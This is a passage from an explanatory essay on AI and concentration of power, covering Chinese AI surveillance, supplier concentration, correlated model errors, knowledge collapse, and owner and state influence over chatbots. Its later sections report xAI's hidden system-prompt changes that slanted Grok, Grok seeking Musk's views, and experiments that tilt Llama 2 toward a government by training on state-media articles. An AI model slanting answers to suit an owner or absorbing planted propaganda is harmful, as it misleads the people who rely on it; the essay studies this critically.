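Governments have been slower than firms to run things by computer, but some tried early. In 1971 Chile's socialist government was taking over many large companies, and it hired the British consultant Stafford Beer to help manage them. His project, Cybersyn, collected production figures from factories by telex, a network of typewriter-like machines, and used a computer in Santiago to check them for unusual changes. A factory's own managers were to hear of a problem first, and officials above them would get involved only if the managers had not solved it within a set time. Beer meant the centre to handle exceptions, much like the manager in Bloom and colleagues' theory.

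The project never got much beyond a prototype. It was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and the government used the telex machines to find out where goods were short and which roads were open. Fast messages contributed more to that success than the forecasting software did. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

From 1962 the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov planned OGAS, a computer network that would gather economic data and help to plan production. It was to have a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones. In 1970 the Soviet leadership declined to fund it in full. The finance minister had opposed it, and rival agencies did not want to give up control of their own information. Ministries then built separate systems, many of which could not exchange data.

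Neither project ran long enough to show whether a computer could have improved national planning. OGAS does show that different parts of a central government can have conflicting interests. A network that gave the top leadership more information would have taken influence from the central ministries, which were well placed to obstruct it.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

China's government has since bought AI on a very large scale, and some of its local authorities publish what they buy. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It identifies the contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

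Prefectures, the administrative level below provinces, bought more after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher (about 18 more incidents), purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher (about 0.7 of a contract). The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and then jumped, as they would if officials were reacting to it.

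A local boom or slump, for example, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from the weather, such as thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The estimated effect was then larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

The places that buy the most AI are often those that expect trouble, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore used the weather again to test whether the technology worked. Weather that tends to set off unrest had less effect in prefectures whose police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result does not seem to reflect only a prefecture's wealth or interest in technology.

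Chinese security agencies that bought more AI then hired fewer police, and a larger share of their new hires went into skilled desk jobs. This is some of the first evidence for the worry that AI will reduce the number of people a ruler needs. The evidence is limited because those agencies still employed many police, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

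The study's main analysis covered purchases by prefectures and left out contracts signed by provinces and the central government, so it does not show that power moved to Beijing. A local police chief with better cameras has more control over local people, but he may be no easier for Beijing to control. China's leaders would like to watch events directly instead of relying on his reports, but the study did not test whether they can.

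### What people hide from the machine

Frightened people write less openly, though cameras can still recognise their faces. The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested how this version of the dictator's dilemma affects AI. In the abstract of his paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he writes that repression leaves less useful information in the data that AI learns from, so the AI performs worse. Using data on censorship in China, he found that AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship, and that its accuracy fell further in a crisis.

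Suppose 1,000 people criticise a mayor online, and after some arrests 900 of them stop or switch to private jokes. A censorship system trained on later posts has examples of open criticism from only 100 people. If a factory then explodes and the other 900 speak out at once, they may use words that nobody in the training data was punished for.

Yang's argument is close to that of the essay *Spirals of Delusion*. A 2023 Crooked Timber piece by a co-author of that essay, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, calls the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and praises Yang for testing specific hypotheses against data.

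Yang's tests and the facial-recognition study both concern systems that governments had before large language models were widely used. Yang makes the argument again in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a paper he presented in 2025, where he calls the difficulty an "authoritarian data problem". But a newer model may partly escape it. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, an article Yang co-wrote, points out that data from democracies are valuable for repressive AI. A model can learn what criticism looks like from people abroad who write freely, even if nobody at home dares to. It would learn less about a county's own scandals and slang, which foreigners do not discuss.

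Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describes another limit, the "calibration dilemma", which applies even when the data are good. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 100 of whom are organising against the government, a low threshold might catch 90 organisers along with 50,000 other people, which could turn a lot of loyal people into opponents. A high threshold might catch 50 organisers along with 1,000 others, leaving half of the organisers free.

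Lian argues that better engineering will not remove this dilemma. That is true of any system that makes mistakes, but better engineering could make the dilemma much smaller. A system that caught 99 of the organisers and only 100 innocent people would leave the government with an easy choice. Lian also argues that Beijing may take authority from local officials after they overdo enforcement. This point is more interesting for centralisation, because it means that a system's errors, as well as its successes, can move decisions to the centre.

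Ordinary people's beliefs about the technology also matter. The University of Georgia's summary of the research calls the idea that AI sees everything a "bluff", which weakens once people discover that coded language or a change of habits can defeat it. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* gives the example of China's 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, which spread across the country despite heavy censorship and surveillance. Some protesters criticised the central leadership directly. This is compatible with the finding on facial recognition, since a technology can reduce the number of protests without preventing a large one.

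### Whether the decisions were better

Most of this evidence is about who held control, not how good the decisions were. Bloom and colleagues recorded how much plant managers could decide, but the results cited here do not show whether plants did better when their managers could decide more. Fewer protests in a Chinese prefecture might mean that officials had dealt with people's complaints, or only that people had stopped voicing them.

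Walmart is the best case for efficiency, because shoppers in Independence could have stayed with their old shops. But its low prices came partly from buying in bulk, so we can't tell from its success how much deciding on stock in Bentonville helped. Greater efficiency can also leave the people on the spot no better off. In a small model in Brynjolfsson and Benzell's paper, a wholesaler obtains everything a local shopkeeper knows and no longer has to bargain with her. The total gain from their business, net of their effort, rises by a third, but the shopkeeper's share falls from half to nothing.

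The evidence is weakest as a guide to AI that can make decisions by itself. A plant manager could see in an ERP system how many orders he had, but he still had to decide whether to hire. In Bloom and colleagues' theory, either a worker learns to solve a problem or a manager solves it for him. A capable enough AI system could solve it without either of them, and it would then matter who set the system's goals and who could overrule it. Either the plant manager or headquarters might do both, and the 2006 figures don't show which is more likely. Researchers could learn a good deal, though, by asking plant managers the same questions again, starting with how much they can spend without asking headquarters.

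## How few AI systems people rely on, and how alike their errors are

If thousands of firms consult the same AI system about hiring, its supplier is a hub, whether each firm leaves the decision to plant managers or to headquarters. The number of such hubs depends on whether one counts suppliers of applications, models, data centres or chips. A chatbot's answer needs all four, and a different company may lead in each.

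### From chips to chatbots

Chip manufacturing has the fewest suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. Counterpoint Research estimates that TSMC had 75 per cent of the market for making chips of all kinds to other companies' designs in the third quarter of 2026, while Samsung, in second place, had 6.4 per cent. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest.

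Ownership of data centres is somewhat less concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter, Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The developers of the best-known models often rent hardware from these companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents from companies including Google and SpaceX, which both sell their own models.

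The same page estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used in December 2025. Its middle estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of a world total of about 17 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* likewise concludes that the five probably used less than half of the total, and OpenAI 10 to 15 per cent. This leaves other organisations plenty of computing power to run other models, though the page warns that the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

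Among applications, ChatGPT is the largest hub. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. More than 100 million individual and business users pay for it. The figures are OpenAI's, collected by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

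ChatGPT has large rivals, however. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, reports that Google's Gemini app had reached a billion monthly users by August 2026, and that Meta had claimed more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. Monthly counts include people who open an app only once, so comparing them with ChatGPT's weekly count understates ChatGPT's lead. Many people also use more than one service, so market shares can't be calculated by adding these figures up. As of July 2026, Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI in revenue thanks to its business customers, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026).

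The layers also matter in different ways. If TSMC's factories stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and the shortage would build over months. If a large cloud company stopped, its customers would notice within seconds. Whoever trains and runs the model controls what a chatbot tells its users, and neither the chipmaker nor the cloud company normally has any say in it.

### A lead that keeps changing hands

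Competition between AI models is strong, but it involves only a few companies. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its May 2026 scores, the top place changed hands six times in the thirteen months after April 2025. OpenAI lost it once to xAI and then twice to Google, and regained it each time.

The differences were small. xAI's Grok 4 led by less than 0.2 points, while the uncertainty range around a leading model's score is usually about ten points wide. The table is therefore better evidence that the leading models were close than of which was best in any given month. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts Anthropic 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, when Epoch's table has OpenAI in front. It also reports that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. A customer who dislikes one supplier's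 prices can therefore find a model nearly as good elsewhere, but usually from one of a handful of companies.

Open-weight models also give customers an alternative to closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Later results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show longer lags in some areas: six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

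The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public tests with private ones, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months could be closer to eight. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, puts the gap on Epoch's index at three to seven months since early 2025, but notes that such tests run every model in a simple standard set-up rather than with the tools it was trained to use.

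Even a model eight months behind the best would have astonished most people a year earlier, but a small firm using one also needs a computer that can run it. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier, so someone with a good home computer is further behind than someone who can rent a large one.

### Who owns the library

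Many developers find open-weight models through another hub, Hugging Face, a website where people publish and download them. In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The site then had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models, according to Nvidia figures reported in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine in large mergers and don't imply wrongdoing. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to rival chips and cloud companies, as Asianet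 Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest* reports.

If Nvidia owned the site, it could not take back models that people had already downloaded, and anyone could offer copies elsewhere where the licence allows it. But it could favour its own chips without removing any models, for example by making sure that new models worked on them first. This would influence what developers find easy more than what they can do.

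Nvidia has ties to many of the companies that might compete with one another, and has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's competition authority found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia (Kirkwood, 2025, *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*). Nvidia does have serious challengers in chip design. Google designs processors with Broadcom, and AMD has won contracts worth billions of dollars from AI developers. But most of these challengers still need TSMC to make their chips.

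### When a hub stops

On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted many services, including Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several banks and the AI search engine Perplexity. Amazon ran several copies of a program that kept a database's internet address up to date, so that if one failed another could carry on. Two of these copies interfered with each other and left the address blank, so programs across Amazon's cloud could no longer find the database.

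Microsoft's cloud failed nine days later after a faulty configuration change. On 18 November, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites and screens out attacks on them, also failed. A database change had doubled the size of a file that its software used to recognise automated visitors. The file was too big for the software, which crashed on Cloudflare's machines around the world. Many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, although OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals and train their models separately.

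Suppose two AI services are each down 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, a firm that subscribes to both will be without AI for less than an hour a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from failures at a company they both rely on, the firm will be without AI for about 44 hours a year. The second subscription still helps, but much less than the firm would expect from counting its suppliers.

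Engineers repaired each of these failures within about a day. When a supplier withdraws a model, however, its customers can do little except wait or switch to another. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 and later suspended it. In August of that year, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor also offers models from other companies, so its users would lose OpenAI's models but keep the tool.

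A firm that has built a product on one model is more exposed if that model fails, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. A spare supplier, like Baran's spare links, helps only if the firm can switch to it after a failure, which requires having already tried the supplier's model on the firm's own work.

### Two firms and one shortlist

Even when every service is working, a second supplier is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models built alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can do harm even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

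Suppose two firms each want to hire one of the same three applicants. One applicant would be worth £100,000 to whichever firm hired her, and the other two would add nothing. A manager who reads the applications ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, and software does so 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise, she is equally likely to be ranked second or third. The firms choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked applicant left on its list.

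If each firm relies on its own manager, the first firm hires the strongest applicant 60 per cent of the time. When it misses her, it takes an ordinary applicant out of the pool, and the second manager then picks her 70 per cent of the time. Together they hire her 88 per cent of the time. If both firms use the software, the first hires her 70 per cent of the time. When it misses her, the second firm works from the same mistaken list and finds her only half the time, so together they hire her 85 per cent of the time. The firms are less likely to hire her when both use the software, even though it is more accurate than a single manager.

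Neither firm can avoid this by acting alone. The table shows what a firm gains on average.

| What the firm does | The other firm uses its manager | The other firm uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its manager | £44,000 | £40,500 |
| Uses the software | £50,500 | £42,500 |

Each firm does better with the software, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then ends up with £42,500, instead of the £44,000 it would get if both used their managers. Their combined result is highest, at £91,000, when one firm uses the software and the other uses its manager, because their mistakes are then independent and one of them has the more accurate method.

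The loss disappears if the software is good enough. In this example, both firms gain from sharing it once it ranks the best applicant first more than 76 per cent of the time. The loss is also small, about 3 per cent of what the two managers would have achieved. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. It leaves other kinds of market to later work.

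### How often models make the same mistake

Firms that buy from different suppliers would escape the problem if different models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large public sets of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

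| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the Helm data, having the same developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, and a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 points. A firm that chooses the two best models from different companies may therefore get less variety than it expects. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has announced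 any connection between them.

When models make the same errors, a second opinion is less reliable, as an invented example shows. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. The stronger model gets 80 right and the weaker 75. Both are wrong on 15, and on nine of those (the 60 per cent in the table) they choose the same wrong answer. They give the same answer to 79 questions, and 70 of those answers are right. Someone who trusts the models whenever they agree will be misled about one time in nine. If the models' errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, that person would be misled about one time in 37.

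The same figures show a problem with using one model to mark another, a common and cheap way to test AI systems. If the stronger model marked the weaker by comparing answers with its own, it would award 79 marks instead of 75. If the weaker model marked the stronger, it would award 79 instead of 80. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, with models overrating those less accurate than themselves and underrating those more accurate.

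Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students who sit the same exam also share common mistakes, and Kim and colleagues had no human group for comparison. Their measure also leaves out how often two models get the same questions wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes this. In the example, it would divide the nine shared mistakes by the 30 questions that at least one model got wrong, giving 30 per cent.

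*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) also found that models make similar errors. It examined 160 questions that all 37 models tested had answered incorrectly. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about eight would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same option, and on six others 36 did.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

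Weak models in the group could explain some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it. If 15 models were each right only 70 per cent of the time and erred independently, as the jury theorem assumes, their majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time. Someone with a question about Colombian law would do better to find out which model is best, or look up the statute, before asking another 14 models.

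### Rejected everywhere

For a job applicant, a shared mistake can mean rejection by every employer. Kim and colleagues simulated this by having 20 models rate applicants using real job descriptions and CVs. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75 per cent would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same people.

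Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, and real firms keep looking until they fill their posts. A second simulation allowed for this, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each hired one person. Half the applicants found a job under every method, so the methods could differ only in who found one and at which firm.

When firms used AI, they did worst if they all relied on one randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. They did best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

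When all the firms used one model, the people who were hired did better, because a few applicants received most of the offers and could pick the job they liked best. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to all 30 firms was about twice as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. That is good for people who have little time to apply for jobs, but it doesn't help anyone the model underrates.

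These results depend on firms having posts to fill. Banks and countries do not have to issue a set number of loans or visas. If every bank used the same model, none would have to reconsider the people it had turned down, so the first simulation would probably be the better guide.

### Rivers of time

Many questions have no right answer, and for these, variety may matter more than accuracy. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two groups, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. They took this as a sign that AI could make human writing and thinking more uniform.

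Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and 750 answers. They disputed the finding that the answers form two groups, but still found plenty of repetition. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. Weavers appeared in 13.6 per cent, less often than sculptors and pickpockets. Many other images, such as a glacier and a calligrapher, were rarer, and the rarest came largely from a few models that gave several metaphors at once. Metaphors for time were also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so the test made the problem look worse than it typically is.

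Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious criticism is of how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. Jiang and colleagues represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and counted two answers as alike if their similarity was above a threshold such as 0.8. They compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones. But any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of them also scored above 0.8. The original answers did so two or three times as often, so some of the sameness was real.

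Neither paper compared models with people on the same questions, so neither shows that models' answers are more alike than human writers' would be. Wenger and Kenett (2025), whom Kim and colleagues cite, made that comparison on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the request reliably produced more varied answers. A poet can easily get something fresher than a river this way, but if a million people accept the first suggestion, most of them will get the river.

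### Cheap answers and new knowledge

People learn partly from what others have written, and more and more of that comes from AI. The economist Andrew Peterson calls the possible result knowledge collapse, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition of it as a "progressive narrowing" of the information available to people.

Suppose 70 per cent of what people have written on a question takes one view, 20 per cent a second and 10 per cent a third. An AI system that favours common answers might give the first view 91 per cent of the time, the second 7 per cent and the third 2 per cent. If people then wrote only what repeated its answers, and a new system learned from their writing and favoured common answers just as strongly, the new system would give the third view about once in 2,400 answers. If half of what people read still came from the original sources, the third view would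 always make up at least 5 per cent of what they read.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that something similar happens without AI when every writer on a subject reads the same top search results. AI makes such copies much easier to produce. Software that detects AI-written text would not solve the problem, because a writer can get a list of great films from ChatGPT and write the article herself. More variety among the models should help, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that it does.

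Peterson worries about the range of existing knowledge, while Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model whether people keep producing knowledge at all. In their model, accurate AI advice can make general knowledge vanish. The model assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who has to understand shares and bonds but also her own tolerance for risk and her other income. People usually learn both kinds of knowledge at once, and in doing so add a little to what everyone knows.

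In an invented example, each of 1,000 people can study investment, which takes time and effort worth £60. Studying improves a person's own decisions by £100, and the knowledge she shares is worth 10p to each of the others. When everyone studies, each person gains a net £40 from her own study and about £100 from other people's. Then an AI system offers free advice worth £80. Studying would now add only £20 for £60 of effort, so everyone stops. At first they are all £40 better off, because the shared knowledge is still useful. Once it goes out of date, each person's gain falls to £80, compared with about £140 before the AI system.

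Less accurate advice would have avoided this. If the advice were worth only £30, studying would still add £70, and people would keep studying. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues find that society can lose when AI becomes more accurate beyond a certain point. The policy Stone Center draws from the model is a temporary ban on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on their accuracy.

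*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) replies that no government could enforce such a cap in most fields, because voters and competitors would object. It also points out that the collapse depends on how readily people give up studying when advice improves, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. And the model assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, which looks increasingly doubtful. If it could, and its help came to be worth more than £140, everyone in the example would be better off. But the reply accepts that people who stop learning make others worse off, and supports investing in institutions that collect and check what people know.

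Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone alive in the model is the same age and makes the same choice. Real societies have grandmothers, who learned things before AI arrived and can pass them on. This would surely slow a collapse, but it would prevent one only if grandchildren kept asking them.

People may also notice when an answer no longer works. A puzzle named after the anthropologist Alan Rogers shows why that matters. Suppose learning for yourself brings a benefit of 10 but takes effort worth 2, while copying takes no effort. At first, copiers do better. But as more people copy, fewer check whether the world has changed, and the copied knowledge goes out of date until copying is also worth only 8. Everyone is then no better off than if nobody could copy.

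In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated a population that could also learn from an AI system, and the puzzle remained. It disappeared when people could learn for themselves after an answer they had copied failed. People can do that only if they find out that the answer was wrong and still know how to learn without AI. The researchers also studied how reliance on AI might weaken that ability.

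In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled AI systems that learn from what people believe and feed a summary back to them. Separate systems, each trained on nearby people or on one topic, improved learning in every setting they considered. Replacing them with a single global system always made people worse informed about at least one thing. A system that retrained too fast could not be relied on to help, however it weighted each person's views.

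## Whether owners can steer what people learn, and who can check them

A company can deliberately change what its AI system tells people, and a government can press it to do so. The largest chatbot has more than a billion weekly users, so one change could reach more people than any newspaper ever has. Its effect would depend on whether those people change their minds and whether anyone outside the company notices.

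### Where a company can change an answer

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, its training data. Developers then train it further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. When they put the model into a chatbot, they add standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users do not normally see. The chatbot may search the web before it answers. It may also refuse to answer, either because of its training or because separate software blocks the request.

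| Point of control | What an owner or government can do | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave text out, or fill the web with text that models will learn from | Public data sets, and signs that a model has memorised a text |
| Later training | Reward answers that favour one view | The finished model's answers, but rarely the reasons for them |
| Standing instructions | Tell the chatbot what to stress or avoid | The instructions, if the company publishes them or users extract them |
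| Choice of sources | Favour or exclude certain sites | The links in an answer, but not the sites left out |
| Refusals | Block a topic or a kind of help | A refusal, but only by the person who receives it |

A company can change its model's standing instructions, or restore the old ones, in minutes. Retraining takes longer, but its effects go further because restrictions trained into a model are present in every copy, while a filter on the company's own service affects only that service's users. Someone who downloads an open-weight model is therefore unaffected by later changes to the instructions but still gets whatever slant the developer trained in.

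Developers can't avoid choosing what a model learns, and the choice isn't always sinister. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They argue that Russian-language text on some subjects mostly reflects the official view because the law suppresses others. Leaving the propaganda in would also have shaped the model's answers. Because the developers published what they did, anyone who disagrees can at least challenge the decision.

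### What happened to Grok

The best-documented case of an owner changing a chatbot's instructions is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X.

In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see this because xAI had left Grok's instructions open to view. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for confirmation. Fortune (2025) reported that the company reversed the change once people pointed it out.

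On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. It promised to publish all its instructions to Grok, review changes before they took effect and monitor Grok around the clock.

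In the third case, the change was official policy. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and over the 4 July weekend xAI instructed it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and xAI took it offline for a time (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

The New York Times then measured the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different instructions xAI had used over time. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically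 pushed Grok's answers* reports that a version xAI sold to businesses without these instructions was much more neutral. The instructions therefore probably caused most of the slant.

Musk could therefore change Grok's answers easily but not precisely. A one-sentence instruction meant to make Grok defer less to newspapers also led it to praise Hitler, and even then many of its answers went against what he wanted. This is evidence that crude instructions give an owner limited control, but it is weaker evidence about what careful training could do.

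The published instructions were also incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Simon Willison noticed that xAI had blamed the July posts partly on a sentence that did not appear in its published history. In tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the instructions had not changed. xAI may have changed something that outsiders could not see.

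When people asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a contentious subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's, though perhaps nobody had told it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* points out that the model's official instructions did not mention his opinions. xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for its maker's. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. If the explanation is right, an owner can influence a chatbot's choice of sources just by being known as its owner.

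All these incidents came to light quickly, but they were also clumsy. Users easily notice when a chatbot answers a question about baseball with a paragraph on South Africa. We cannot tell from the record how many subtler changes, at xAI or elsewhere, have gone undetected.

### State media in the training data

A government can influence a model without any power over its developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that tested this, most of them about China.

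Researchers compared about 189 million Chinese-language documents in a public training set with roughly 530,000 newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government and 199,000 from an app that carries official material. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with one or the other, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had presumably spread by copying.

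Companies do not publish what they train commercial models on, so the researchers looked for traces of the training data in the models' output. They gave several models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases appeared in their training data.

To test the effect, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese about China's politics. Training on other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered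 that China was a democracy.

If commercial models had learned from the same material, they should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time, against about half the time for questions that had nothing to do with China. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there, the less free the press was, the more models favoured the government when asked in the local language.

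These models are old, but Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has repeated the main tests on current ones and found similar results. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89 across 38 countries, and newer models completed far more of the state-media phrases.

The 75 per cent figure measures how often one answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. People who write in Chinese may also think better of China's government for reasons unrelated to state media. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is conclusive and think the influence has so far been unintentional. The Llama experiment is the strongest evidence because it changed only the training data. It makes the other results hard to dismiss, although no one outside the companies can repeat it on a commercial model.

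Eddie Yang, one of the two lead authors, found that censorship makes a censor's own AI less accurate. The same censorship leaves foreign companies with training texts that are more flattering to the censor.

### Requests that Chinese models refuse

Chinese rules require companies that offer generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models to find out which requests such restrictions affect. They changed only the place in a political request, setting it in China, a foreign democracy or an imaginary country. Models developed in China were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. General caution about politics is unlikely to explain this difference, since it should affect all three versions similarly.

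They also varied whether a request supported or criticised the government and whether it would help people to act together, and the second mattered more. The Chinese models tended to refuse to help organise even peaceful gatherings in support of the government. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors left up a lot of harsh criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

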